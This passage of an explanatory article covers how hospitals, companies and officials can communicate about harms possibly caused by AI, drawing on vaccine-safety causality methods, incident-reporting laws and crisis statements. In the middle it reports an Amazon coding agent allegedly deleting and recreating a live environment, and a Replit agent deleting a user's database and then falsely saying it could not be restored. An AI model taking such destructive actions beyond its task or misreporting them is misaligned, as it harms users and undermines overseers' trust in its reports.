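For the hospital, that means asking separate questions about each patient. It also means asking separately whether A's model produced the tenfold dose and whether that dose killed the patient, because the two questions need different evidence and different experts. A press release about "the death caused by the AI error" would imply that the answer to both is yes.

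Next comes a checklist. It covers evidence for other causes, known links between the vaccine and the event, the timing, evidence against a link, and other factors such as the patient's earlier illnesses. The search for other causes comes first for good reason. When a teenage girl in the United Kingdom died after an HPV vaccination, people initially blamed the vaccine, but a post-mortem found a malignant tumour in her chest. An algorithm then guides the reviewers from their answers to a category:

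| WHO category | What it means | What it could mean for one of the overdoses |
|---|---|---|
| A. Consistent with a causal link | The product, a quality defect, an error in using it or a stress response explains the event | The model tends to misplace decimal points, an update broke it, or the hospital's software misread its answer |
| B. Indeterminate | The timing fits but the evidence is too thin, or the evidence conflicts | The assistant was on, but the log shows only the final dose |
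| C. Inconsistent with a causal link | Something else explains the event | A doctor typed the order by hand, or the infusion pump failed |
| D. Unclassifiable | Key information is missing | Someone deleted the log |

Categories B and D are easy to misreport. "Investigators could not link the model to the overdose" might mean that they found another explanation or that company A never sent the records, so a spokesperson should say which.

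Causation in an individual case is usually easier to prove for software than for vaccines. WHO's example of strong proof is a mumps vaccine suspected in at least 311 cases of meningitis, where laboratories isolated the vaccine virus from the spinal fluid of 96 patients. The hospital's equivalent evidence is the stored request to the model and the model's stored answer. If the request was correct and the model returned 50 units instead of 5, the model made the mistake, whatever anyone else did afterwards.

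Engineers can also repeat the exposure. WHO cites as useful evidence of a link the case of a patient who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, three times, each within weeks of a tetanus vaccination. No doctor would deliberately arrange that, but an engineer can send a model the same dosing request 1,000 times without hurting anyone. Even one answer with a tenfold error would show that the model can make the mistake. A thousand correct answers would not rule it out, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000 for that request. They would also be weak evidence about the accident if the developer has changed the model since then.

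WHO's method relies partly on published evidence, which is scarce for a new product. Some critics argue that the current classification made it too easy to dismiss deaths after a five-in-one childhood vaccine in Sri Lanka and Vietnam. The danger of dismissing harm too easily is greater with AI models, because developers may replace them before anyone has published a study of them. The method's reliability is also a concern. WHO tested it in 2017 with assessors in India and Zimbabwe and reported "realistic agreement," which is vague.

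### Are three overdoses more than usual?

Harm happens without AI too. In October 2006 four elderly people in Israel died soon after flu vaccinations, and officials paused the campaign. Investigators found that 0.01% to 0.02% of people of that age would normally die within seven days of a vaccination. That would mean four to eight deaths among 40,000 such people, even if the vaccine caused none of them.

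The hospital can make the same comparison between observed and expected cases. Suppose the assistant has handled 12,000 orders since its last update, and the hospital usually sees one serious dosing error per 10,000 orders. The hospital would then expect 12,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1.2 errors, and it has observed three.

If errors are independent and the usual rate still holds, the count should roughly follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. With an expected number λ, the chance of seeing k or more errors is:

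P(k or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × [1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

For three or more errors, the bracket contains 1 + 1.2 + 0.72 = 2.92. Multiplying by e^(−1.2) (about 0.301) gives 0.88. Subtracting that from 1 leaves 0.12, so the hospital would see three or more errors by chance about 12% of the time.

| Serious errors found | Chance of at least that many at the usual rate | What a spokesperson can say | What the result does not support |
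|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | "One serious error in this many orders is about what we normally see." | "The assistant is safe." |
| 3 | 12% | "Three is more than we would expect, but it could be chance. We are checking each order." | "The error rate is normal," or "The assistant has raised it." |
| 6 | 0.15% | "We are seeing more serious errors than chance is likely to explain. We don't yet know why." | "The AI caused them." |

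The 12% is how often a hospital in which nothing had changed would have a count this high. It is easy to misread as the probability that the assistant did not cause the harm.

An unremarkable count isn't much reassurance either. Suppose the assistant had tripled the rate of serious errors, so that the hospital should expect 3.6. It would still see fewer than six about 84% of the time, so a hospital that waited for six before raising the alarm would probably miss the increase.

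The result also depends heavily on what the hospital counts. All three errors were tenfold overdoses. If such errors normally occur once in 100,000 orders, the expected number falls to 0.12, and the chance of three or more falls to about 1 in 3,800. But hospitals rarely detect every dosing error, and staff look harder after a scandal. If the true rate of serious errors had always been 1 in 4,000 orders, the hospital should have expected three. The team should write down its definition and time window before looking at the count, or someone will choose the ones that give the answer they prefer. For instance, counting only the 36 hours in which the overdoses happened would make almost any cluster look alarming.

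It also matters which model answered. Suppose A's model handled 10,000 of the orders and B's handled 2,000, and all three errors came from B's. B's expected number of errors is only 0.2, and the chance of three or more is about 0.1%. The overall count could have been bad luck, but the split points strongly to something about the orders that went to B. That could be B's model, the hospital's connection to it, or the kind of patient whose orders went there.

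This makes the total number of orders as important as the number of errors. The hospital knows how many orders it placed, but it may need A and B to confirm how many each model answered, and only they know how the same models performed for other customers. A company can say that serious errors are "extremely rare" without disclosing the total. The press office should ask for both numbers and shouldn't repeat a rate it can't calculate.

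### When several things went wrong

Suppose the logs show that A's model suggested 50 units instead of 5. The hospital had switched off the maximum-dose warning because it sounded too often, the screen didn't show the patient's previous dose, and a tired doctor approved the order. Did AI cause the overdose?

WHO describes a direct cause as a factor without which the effect would not have occurred, and accepts that there may be several. The model's answer was a cause by that test. The missing warning, the screen and the approval may also have been causes, if changing any of them would have stopped the dose. Human error and the AI could therefore both have caused the harm.

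In February 2026, Amazon publicly disputed whether AI had caused an outage. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that four people told the Financial Times that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had let an AI coding tool called Kiro make changes in mid-December. Kiro reportedly chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and a system that customers used was down for 13 hours. GeekWire called Amazon's response an "unusually pointed public rebuttal".

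Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It confirmed that the outage had affected Cost Explorer, a tool that helps customers track their spending, and said that it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". Amazon's account therefore confirms that there was an outage and a permissions problem, and that AI tools were involved. The claim that Kiro decided to delete the environment still rests on the newspaper's unnamed sources.

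Amazon's main argument was that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. That may well be true, but the dispute was about what did happen in December, and an engineer with the same permissions might have made a smaller change. Amazon also said that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To check this observed-versus-expected claim, an outsider would need to know how many changes were made with and without AI and how many of each went wrong, but Amazon's statements include neither figure.

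The Decoder suggests that the new peer review rule is hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of user error. This is a weak inference, since a second reviewer can catch mistakes made by a person as well as those made by a program.

The outage's apparent size depended on the wording. Amazon wrote in its blog post that the outage was in one of its 39 regions worldwide, but told The Decoder that it was in one of its two regions in mainland China. Both descriptions are accurate, but customers in China would have found the second more informative. The number of outages was also disputed. The Standard repeated the Financial Times report of at least two. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but according to The Decoder, Amazon had said only that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

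A similar dispute followed in March over Amazon's shopping site, which had four serious incidents in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting, according to the Financial Times. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

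That explanation is more useful than the word "caused" because it includes each step. The wiki was out of date, the agent drew a wrong conclusion from it, and the engineer acted on that conclusion. Readers can see that both AI and people contributed. Once the hospital has the evidence, it should describe its overdoses the same way, stating what the model suggested, what the software displayed, who approved it, and which safeguard was off. Until then, it should keep to the neutral phrase "a harm following the use of an AI tool".

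### Minab: months without published findings

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. KEYT reported that, according to Iranian state media, 168 children and 14 adults died, though other counts are lower. The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield, and helped to plan strikes. People asked whether AI had chosen the school.

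An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military knew almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. By 11 March the New York Times was reporting a preliminary finding of American responsibility. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for accountability and reform the next day, citing reports that the targeting data were out of date. Investigators submitted their findings to the military's regional command in April, according to KEYT, but officials then wanted to examine failures that went back years. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported in July that members of Congress were still asking to see the results. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

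Meanwhile, the public had to rely on leaks and reconstructions, which gave different impressions:

- In March, unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Semafor added that human reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.
- The Decoder reported that the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school.
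- In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the targeting platform itself contained the alerts.
- In September, International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased review that reportedly listed three contributing factors: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system.
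- In November, former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed during the war.

These accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. A system can work as programmed, receive bad data, and help people strike a school faster than they can check the target. The September headline blames the AI system, but the article's summary lists it as one of three factors. Readers who saw only the March and September headlines would have concluded that investigators had changed their minds.

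Maven reportedly used Claude, a model made by Anthropic. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A developer may be unable to say what its model did because its customer holds the records.

Minab is an extreme case because much of the evidence is presumably secret and a military at war holds it. Still, the Pentagon could have given a status report in the IHR sense within days, saying what it had hit and what it was checking, without first determining what part the software played.

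### Who must report an AI incident

Several AI laws now require companies to report serious incidents, but they cover less than their names suggest. This was the position in December 2026:

| Rule | Status | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public see the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Little practical effect yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules | A serious incident to which a high-risk AI system has, or is reasonably likely to have, a causal link | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Not as a rule |
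| EU general-purpose AI code of practice | In use by the companies that signed it | A serious incident involving one of a signatory's most capable models | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious security breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not as a rule |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" at a developer of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable public authority | No, only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
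| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Broadly the same as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No, only a summary |

Article 73 would fit the overdoses best, but it is the weakest of these at present. The European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, a death involving an AI medical device would mostly go through the existing reporting system for devices. The hospital could still adopt two ideas from the article now. A company may send an incomplete first report and finish it later, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation.

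The code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026. If the overdoses happened in Europe and A's model was capable enough to qualify, A might have ten days to report the death, though the hospital would not necessarily learn what was in the report.

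California's law sets a much higher threshold. Its critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is generally a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Three overdoses caused by a misplaced decimal point would almost certainly not count under California's law or New York's.

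Older law may work better. In the United States, a hospital that learns that a medical device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer within ten working days. This is a sensible trigger because the hospital doesn't have to establish the cause before reporting. The FDA also publishes many device reports in a searchable database. However, the rule applies only if the dosing assistant counts as a medical device, and some software that advises clinicians does not.

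A spokesperson can therefore say "We have reported this to the regulator" without implying that the AI was at fault. If a company says it had no reportable incident, this may mean only that the harm fell below a legal threshold, and journalists should ask which one.

### Incident databases and press reports

Few official reports are public, so journalists often turn to AI incident databases. These are useful for finding precedents. If a database lists four earlier cases in which a chatbot misplaced a decimal point, the hospital has a reason to check for the same fault. But most entries start from press coverage, and the people who maintain the databases rarely have access to logs.

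The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, runs one such monitor. A typical entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns*, has a short summary, an explanation of why the event is classed as a hazard and not an incident, and a list of news articles. The summary and explanation are both labelled as AI-generated, and the page warns readers not to report its contents as the official view of the OECD. So even if the monitor had an entry on the overdoses, company B would mislead a reporter by saying "The OECD has classified the overdoses as an AI incident."

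VAERS, the American database of reports of harm after vaccination, has long had a similar problem. Physicians who reviewed its reports of deaths after measles, mumps and rubella vaccination found no pattern that suggested a causal link. Many of the deaths involved children with serious existing illnesses or were probably unrelated to vaccination. The physicians had medical records and autopsy reports, but a database of press reports doesn't contain equivalent evidence.

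Counting entries can't replace the observed-versus-expected test either, because the databases don't record how many people use each model. If company A's model appears in 30 entries and company B's in five, A's model may be worse, or A may have ten times as many customers and a better-known name.

### Why a chatbot's apology isn't evidence

Someone will eventually ask A's chatbot whether it caused the overdoses. It may well apologise, and a screenshot of the apology will look like an admission even if the chatbot didn't cause them.

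A chatbot generates its answer from its training, the conversation so far and any documents or tools it can use. Unless someone has connected it to the hospital's logs, it has no record of the three requests. If the question assumes that it was at fault ("Why did you give my mother ten times her dose?"), its answer may accept that premise. It may also be repeating the nurse's post. An admission of fault from the chatbot is therefore weak evidence, and so is a denial, which company A should keep in mind before quoting one.

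Around the start of 2026, a user asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to write a heartfelt apology for producing sexualised images of minors. It did, and several news outlets reported that Grok had apologised. Grok also wrote a defiant non-apology when asked for one. It wrote both texts to fit the requests, so neither showed what xAI had found out or regretted.

An AI system's account of an incident it was involved in may be unreliable. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, then told him that he could not restore it. He tried anyway and succeeded. Because the agent had been wrong about something so easy to test, there was little reason to trust its explanation of why it had deleted the data.

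The exact request, the model's answer, its version number and the actions the software took are all evidence if they were recorded at the time of the event, as long as someone can show that nobody has altered the records. Investigators should also keep any reasoning the model wrote out before it answered, although this can leave out what actually influenced the answer. An explanation that someone requests from the model the next day belongs in the rumour log. Once the press office has checked that the chatbot has no access to the patients' records, it can say so to a reporter who rings about the chatbot's confession.

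## Writing the first statement before the cause is known

A reporter who accepts that the chatbot has no information about the patients will ask what the hospital knows. On the first day, the hospital can confirm three overdoses and a death, but not their cause. A holding statement is the first public statement an organisation makes before it knows the cause, and it has to make this limited information useful to the public.

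### What WHO asks for

The *Vaccine crisis communication manual* (2022), from WHO's European office, includes sample wording for officials who have "no or very limited information". In it, officials express sympathy, promise to use all available resources to find the cause, and say that regular updates will follow on a website and at daily press briefings. A ministry could publish this within minutes, but a worried parent would not learn from it what happened or whether to keep tomorrow's vaccination appointment.

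WHO's *Safety events* (2017), a checklist for facing the media, is more detailed. It covers the facts, the likelihood of a causal link, the scope of the investigation, and when and where the conclusion will appear. It also includes expressing sympathy, whatever the cause, and assuring people of complete transparency. WHO's *Four immediate steps when responding to an event that may erode trust* advises officials to say where there are uncertainties and what they are doing to reduce them. WHO's *Communicating risk in public health emergencies* (2017), a formal guideline, adds that messages should avoid technical explanations and promote actions people can realistically take.

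Combined, these give a holding statement six parts:

1. Sympathy for the people affected.
2. What happened, in numbers where possible.
3. What the organisation does not know.
4. What it is doing to find out.
5. What people should do now.
6. When and where the next update will appear.

Two items on the media checklist don't transfer well to AI. A health ministry can sometimes say on the first day that a causal link is unlikely, because it has years of data on the vaccine and knows how often unvaccinated people get the same illness. A hospital has no such data on a model that its developer updated last week, so it shouldn't say how likely a link is until someone has read the logs. A hospital also can't keep a promise of complete transparency, because it has to protect patients' records. WHO's *Vaccination and trust* (2017), a review of the research behind this advice, concludes that showing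 transparency through actions matters more than declaring it.

The statements differ more in their purpose. The main objective in the 2022 manual is to sustain or restore public trust in immunisation, and its sample text for the later stages of a crisis includes the claims that vaccination saves lives and that the benefits far outweigh the risks. That is reasonable for a measles vaccine with decades of evidence behind it, because a scare can kill children. A developer that used the same wording about a dosing assistant would be advertising. The hospital's objective should be to keep patients safe and taking the medicines they need, whatever happens to the assistant's reputation.

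WHO recommends trying to be first with the news, good or bad, and sharing what is known while the investigation continues. Its research review recommends preparing holding statements in advance and never answering "No comment". Spokespeople should repeat what they know even when there is nothing new, and say openly what they are unsure of.

### How good the evidence is

WHO's 2017 guideline strongly recommends that authorities tell the public explicitly what is and isn't known at a given time, based on evidence it rates as moderate quality. A "strong" rating means that the expert panel thought the advice should apply in all settings, but it indicates little about the size of the benefit. The panel made many strong recommendations on moderate or low-quality evidence because case reports suggested that the actions were useful, feasible and fair. It also made a strong recommendation about budgets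 for risk communication, using evidence it rated as very low quality.

The reviews behind the guideline found that acknowledging uncertainty and not hiding bad news both predicted higher trust. Reports on the Ebola cases in the United States suggested that officials had worsened the panic by at first leaving out breaches of infection control. But the reviews also found that rapid changes in information can damage trust. The hospital's count of overdoses is bound to change, so the hospital should say so in its first statement.

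### Experiments on admitting uncertainty

Communicators often fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global temperature. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The third saw the figure and read that there was some uncertainty and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

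The researchers then ran a version on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with COVID-19 figures, first in 12 countries and then in the United Kingdom. The table shows the change in trust, in standard deviations, compared with giving a single figure. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

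| Study | Participants | Adding a range | Adding a vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments pooled | 4,249 | Number −0.15; source −0.03 (not significant) | Number −0.55; source −0.21 |
| van der Bles and colleagues, BBC News | 1,531 | No significant effect on either | No such version |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | 10,519 | Number −0.11; source not significant | Number −0.19; source −0.09 |
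| Kerr and colleagues, United Kingdom | 2,309 | No significant effect on either | Number −0.25; source not significant |

Giving a range barely reduces trust in the source, while vaguely admitting uncertainty reduces it a little more. This held even for migration figures, where people's existing attitudes affected how much they trusted the number but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. A single hedging word does little to convey uncertainty. Readers who saw "an estimated" 116,000 did not think the figure was any less certain.

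Neither kind of admission raised trust in Kerr and colleagues' studies, so these results don't show that candour wins it. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier work, reports that between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. The better argument for candour is that people need the information and that giving it loses little trust. The experiments also ended too early to test how people react when the number changes the next day, which is the hospital's real problem.

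Nobody can give a range for an unknown cause, but the hospital can still avoid vagueness by being specific about its search. People learn much more from "We have checked 8,000 of 12,000 orders" than from "there is some uncertainty about the extent of the problem".

Candour can also discourage the behaviour that health authorities want. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes preregistered experiments (the researchers fixed their plans in advance) with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. Michael Bang Petersen and his colleagues compared vague, reassuring messages about a COVID-19 vaccine with open descriptions of its good or bad features. Openness about bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to take it, and it lowered trust and increased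 belief in conspiracy theories.

An honest statement from the hospital may therefore lead some patients to refuse a drug. Rather than being vague to avoid this, the hospital would do better to tell patients in the same statement how to get their dose checked.

Clarity matters too. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, and almost 35% said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265, about 91% blamed incomprehensible communication and about 61% felt key information was missing. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because people aren't always good judges of what changed their minds and the survey covered only the hesitant.

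### What happened when officials paused a vaccine

On 13 April 2021, the CDC and the FDA recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Nearly 7 million people had received the vaccine, and the agencies had six reports of a rare type of blood clot in the brain among recent recipients. They lifted the pause ten days later. Critics worried that the pause would put people off vaccination altogether.

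*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) used two online surveys that included 56,193 unvaccinated American adults. The share who were hesitant or opposed rose by about 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and about 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. If the pause had badly damaged confidence, the rise should have sped up.

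The study had no comparison group, though, and willing people kept leaving the unvaccinated sample as they got vaccinated, which would push up the hesitant share even without the pause. The average also hides a rise in hesitancy during the pause among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, whose hesitancy had been falling beforehand and levelled off afterwards.

The pause reduced confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine more than in COVID-19 vaccines generally. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, showed the CDC's web page to two groups of unvaccinated adults, 557 people in total. Nearly half said the pause had reduced their confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. About two-thirds reported no change in their confidence in COVID-19 vaccines generally, and about three-quarters reported no change in their intention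 to get one of the other two available vaccines.

The same study suggests that a statement should give the number of reports if it is known. The CDC's page mentioned "a small number of reports". When the researchers asked people to guess the number, 69% of the more sceptical group and 47% of the other group guessed 100 or more. There were six reports, and saying so would have been more accurate and more reassuring. The participants were volunteers from an online panel, not a representative sample, but an error this large probably isn't limited to them.

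The clots turned out to be a real, very rare side effect, and in May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine's use.

This is modest encouragement for pausing an AI product. The public may not lose faith in every similar tool, but the developer should expect its own product to suffer, which is why the developer may be slower to pause than the hospital. There are also some differences to plan for:

- Americans could get another vaccine, often at the same clinic. The hospital has only calculation by hand to fall back on, so pharmacists have to be ready first.
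- The hospital should pause both models until it knows which one answered. Pausing only A's would send every order to B's.
- Before either developer changes its model, the hospital should ask both to save the current version and the logs.

The announcement should also give the conditions for ending the pause. Otherwise people may assume that commercial pressure caused a quiet restart, or take a long silence as proof of guilt.

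### "NOT airborne"

WHO made its worst mistake of this kind on 28 March 2020, when it posted "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne" on social media. In the same post, it said that the virus spread mainly through droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, and advised people to keep one metre apart, disinfect surfaces and wash their hands.

Scientists had not settled whether the virus was airborne. Specialists in infection control also used "airborne" narrowly, for diseases such as measles that spread over long distances in very fine particles, while most readers would have taken the post to mean that they couldn't catch the virus from the air in a room. WHO's technical advice at the time was more careful and allowed for airborne spread during certain medical procedures.

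The correction took a long time. In July 2020, 239 scientists supported an open appeal to health authorities to recognise airborne transmission. Days later, WHO acknowledged that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated indoor spaces. In spring 2021 it revised its public advice to say people could catch the virus by inhaling it, and in December 2021 it finally used the word "airborne" on its main page about transmission. Soumya Swaminathan, then WHO's chief scientist, told *Science* in November 2022 that WHO should have done this much earlier.

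WHO's 2017 guideline had already recommended stating what is and isn't known. A post that followed it might have read: "Close contact seems to carry the most risk. We don't yet know how far the virus can travel through the air. Keep your distance, and open windows where you can." This version is hardly longer than the original, and it would have stayed true. It would also have recommended ventilation, an easy precaution that the original's false certainty made seem pointless.

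A developer could easily make the same mistake by posting "FACT: our model does NOT set doses." Its engineers might mean that a doctor has to approve each suggestion, but a patient would take it to mean that the model had no part in the overdose.

### What Cruise left out

A statement can mislead even when each sentence in it is true. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

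Cruise told reporters that another driver had hit the woman first and that its car had braked hard to reduce the impact, but didn't mention that the car had dragged her. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers found that staff kept giving the press this account after they had learned of the dragging. Company leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the original collision.

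The staff who met regulators on 3 October also knew about the dragging. According to the law firm, they played or tried to play the full video but did not point out the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have prevented some officials from seeing it. The firm, which Cruise was paying, concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive, but it blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

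Regulators were harsher. On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. The department said the video it first saw ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million over crash reports that omitted the dragging. That November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month, citing cost and competition.

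Cruise was right that the other driver had started the accident, which made the omission tempting. It also made the omission worse, because journalists who had repeated the company's account felt deceived when they learned the rest. Before publishing, someone should ask which fact the organisation would least like a reporter to find. If that fact bears on safety, it belongs in the statement. For example, if the hospital's managers had switched off the warning for very large doses, "A doctor approved every order" would be true but badly misleading.

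Cruise also failed to withdraw its first account. Staff need one current, timestamped version and instructions to stop using the previous one.

### Three statements for the hospital

Suppose the hospital publishes its first statement two hours after it learns of the third overdose. It has told the families and switched off the assistant, and has enough pharmacists to keep the promises below.

> We are very sorry that three of our patients have received about ten times the correct dose of a medicine. One of them has died. We have spoken to all three families. For all three orders, staff used a software assistant that suggests doses. We do not yet know whether the mistake came from the assistant, other software or a person. We have not confirmed whether the overdose caused the death. At 2 p.m. we switched off the assistant on every ward as a precaution. Pharmacists are checking about 12,000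 earlier orders, and the number of patients affected may rise. If you are in hospital, a pharmacist will check your next dose before you receive it. Please talk to us before refusing a medicine. If you have gone home with a new prescription since the 1st, ring the number below and we will check it. We will publish an update here at 8 p.m., even if we have nothing new to report.

The statement gives no opinion on A's or B's model. It doesn't mention the nurse either, because attacking her would frighten other staff into silence and defending her would endorse a claim that nobody has checked.

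By 24 hours, pharmacists have checked two-thirds of the orders and found three more patients.

> We have now found six patients who received a seriously wrong dose after staff used the assistant, up from the three we reported yesterday. One patient has died, and doctors are monitoring the other five. We have checked 8,000 of about 12,000 orders, so this number may change again. Six is more than we would normally expect, and one reason may be that we are looking harder than usual. We still do not know the cause. The assistant uses AI models from two companies. We asked both for their records yesterday afternoon, and one has replied. The assistant remains off, and our advice to patients has not changed. We will publish the next update at noon tomorrow.

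The statement gives the earlier count beside the new one, so nobody has to find the change on their own. It presents the count of six as a warning sign but not as proof, consistent with the probability calculation for dosing errors.

At 72 hours the count falls, and the records identify the model.

> We have finished checking all 12,000 orders. Five patients received about ten times the correct dose after staff used the assistant. We previously said six, but in the sixth case a doctor entered the dose without using the assistant. Company B's model, not Company A's, handled all five requests. We do not yet know whether B's model gave the wrong dose or our own software misread its answer. In March we switched off a warning for very large doses on these wards because it sounded too often. We have switched it back on and are investigating whether it would have prevented the overdoses. We have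 told the regulator and the other hospitals that use the assistant. We ask hospitals that use B's model for dosing to have a pharmacist check each dose until we know more. The assistant will stay off until outside investigators have reported to us. We will publish our next update at noon on Friday.

Naming B is fair at this stage because the records support it and other hospitals need to know. The hospital should give B a short time to check the facts before publication, but no veto. The statement doesn't clear A's model in general, since it might have a similar fault that these five requests didn't trigger. Cruise's experience most clearly supports keeping the paragraph about the warning, which the hospital's lawyers will most want to delete.

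### "No evidence that our model caused harm"

Suppose that two hours after the news breaks, company B posts a single sentence: "We have found no evidence that our model caused harm." B's engineers have not yet opened the logs. The sentence is true, but most readers will assume that B has already looked for evidence.

The value of such a sentence as evidence depends on the search behind it. If nobody has looked, B will have found no evidence whether or not its model was at fault, so the sentence should not change anyone's mind. Suppose instead that engineers have run a check that catches a faulty model 90% of the time and never flags a sound one. The chance of finding nothing is then 10% if the model is at fault and 100% if it isn't. Someone who began with a 50% estimate that the model was at fault should lower it to about 9%, because 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.09. The public can't tell from the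 sentence alone whether it is worthless or quite strong evidence.

The rest of the sentence can mislead too. "Our model" may exclude B's other software, including the part that passes the answer to the hospital. "Caused" may mean that B blames the doctor who approved the dose. "Harm" leaves out wrong answers that a pharmacist caught in time.

| What B has actually done | What B could honestly say |
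|---|---|
| Nothing yet | "We have not examined the records. We have saved them and will start tonight." |
| Found one of the five answers, which was correct | "The one answer we have checked gave the correct dose. We are still looking for the other four." |
| Compared all five stored answers with the requests | "Our model gave the correct dose in all five answers. We have given the records to the hospital so that it can check." |
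| Found a wrong answer | "Our model suggested 50 units when the correct dose was 5. We do not yet know why." |

WHO's media checklist allows officials to say that there are no indications of a link, if that is true. An AI company should say this only if it also explains what it has checked. Stronger denials may not work. In research that WHO cites, strong claims that a vaccine carried no risk made people think it was riskier.

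### Saying that something is being withheld

An apology often carries less legal risk than the hospital's lawyers may fear. In England and Wales, an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence, and many American states keep expressions of sympathy out of at least some lawsuits. These protections vary, and some do not cover an outright admission of fault. The hospital's liability insurance may also forbid it to admit fault without the insurer's consent. It can still say that three patients received the wrong dose, and its lawyers should review the wording in advance so that they don't hold up the warning.

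Privacy is a firmer limit. When only three patients are involved, a neighbour could identify one of them from an age, a ward and the name of a drug, even if the hospital doesn't name the patients. US federal privacy rules protect a patient's health information for 50 years after death. Even if a family speaks publicly about the case, the hospital still needs permission to confirm the details.

Security is the hardest of these to judge from outside. Suppose an odd way of writing a decimal point makes B's model multiply a dose by ten. Publishing the exact request would help other hospitals test their systems, and might also help someone cause an overdose on purpose. The hospital could give the request to B, the regulator and other users of the model, while telling the public only about the precaution. (OpenAI and Anthropic faced a much larger version of this problem when they withheld their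 methods for attacking cryptography in December 2026.)

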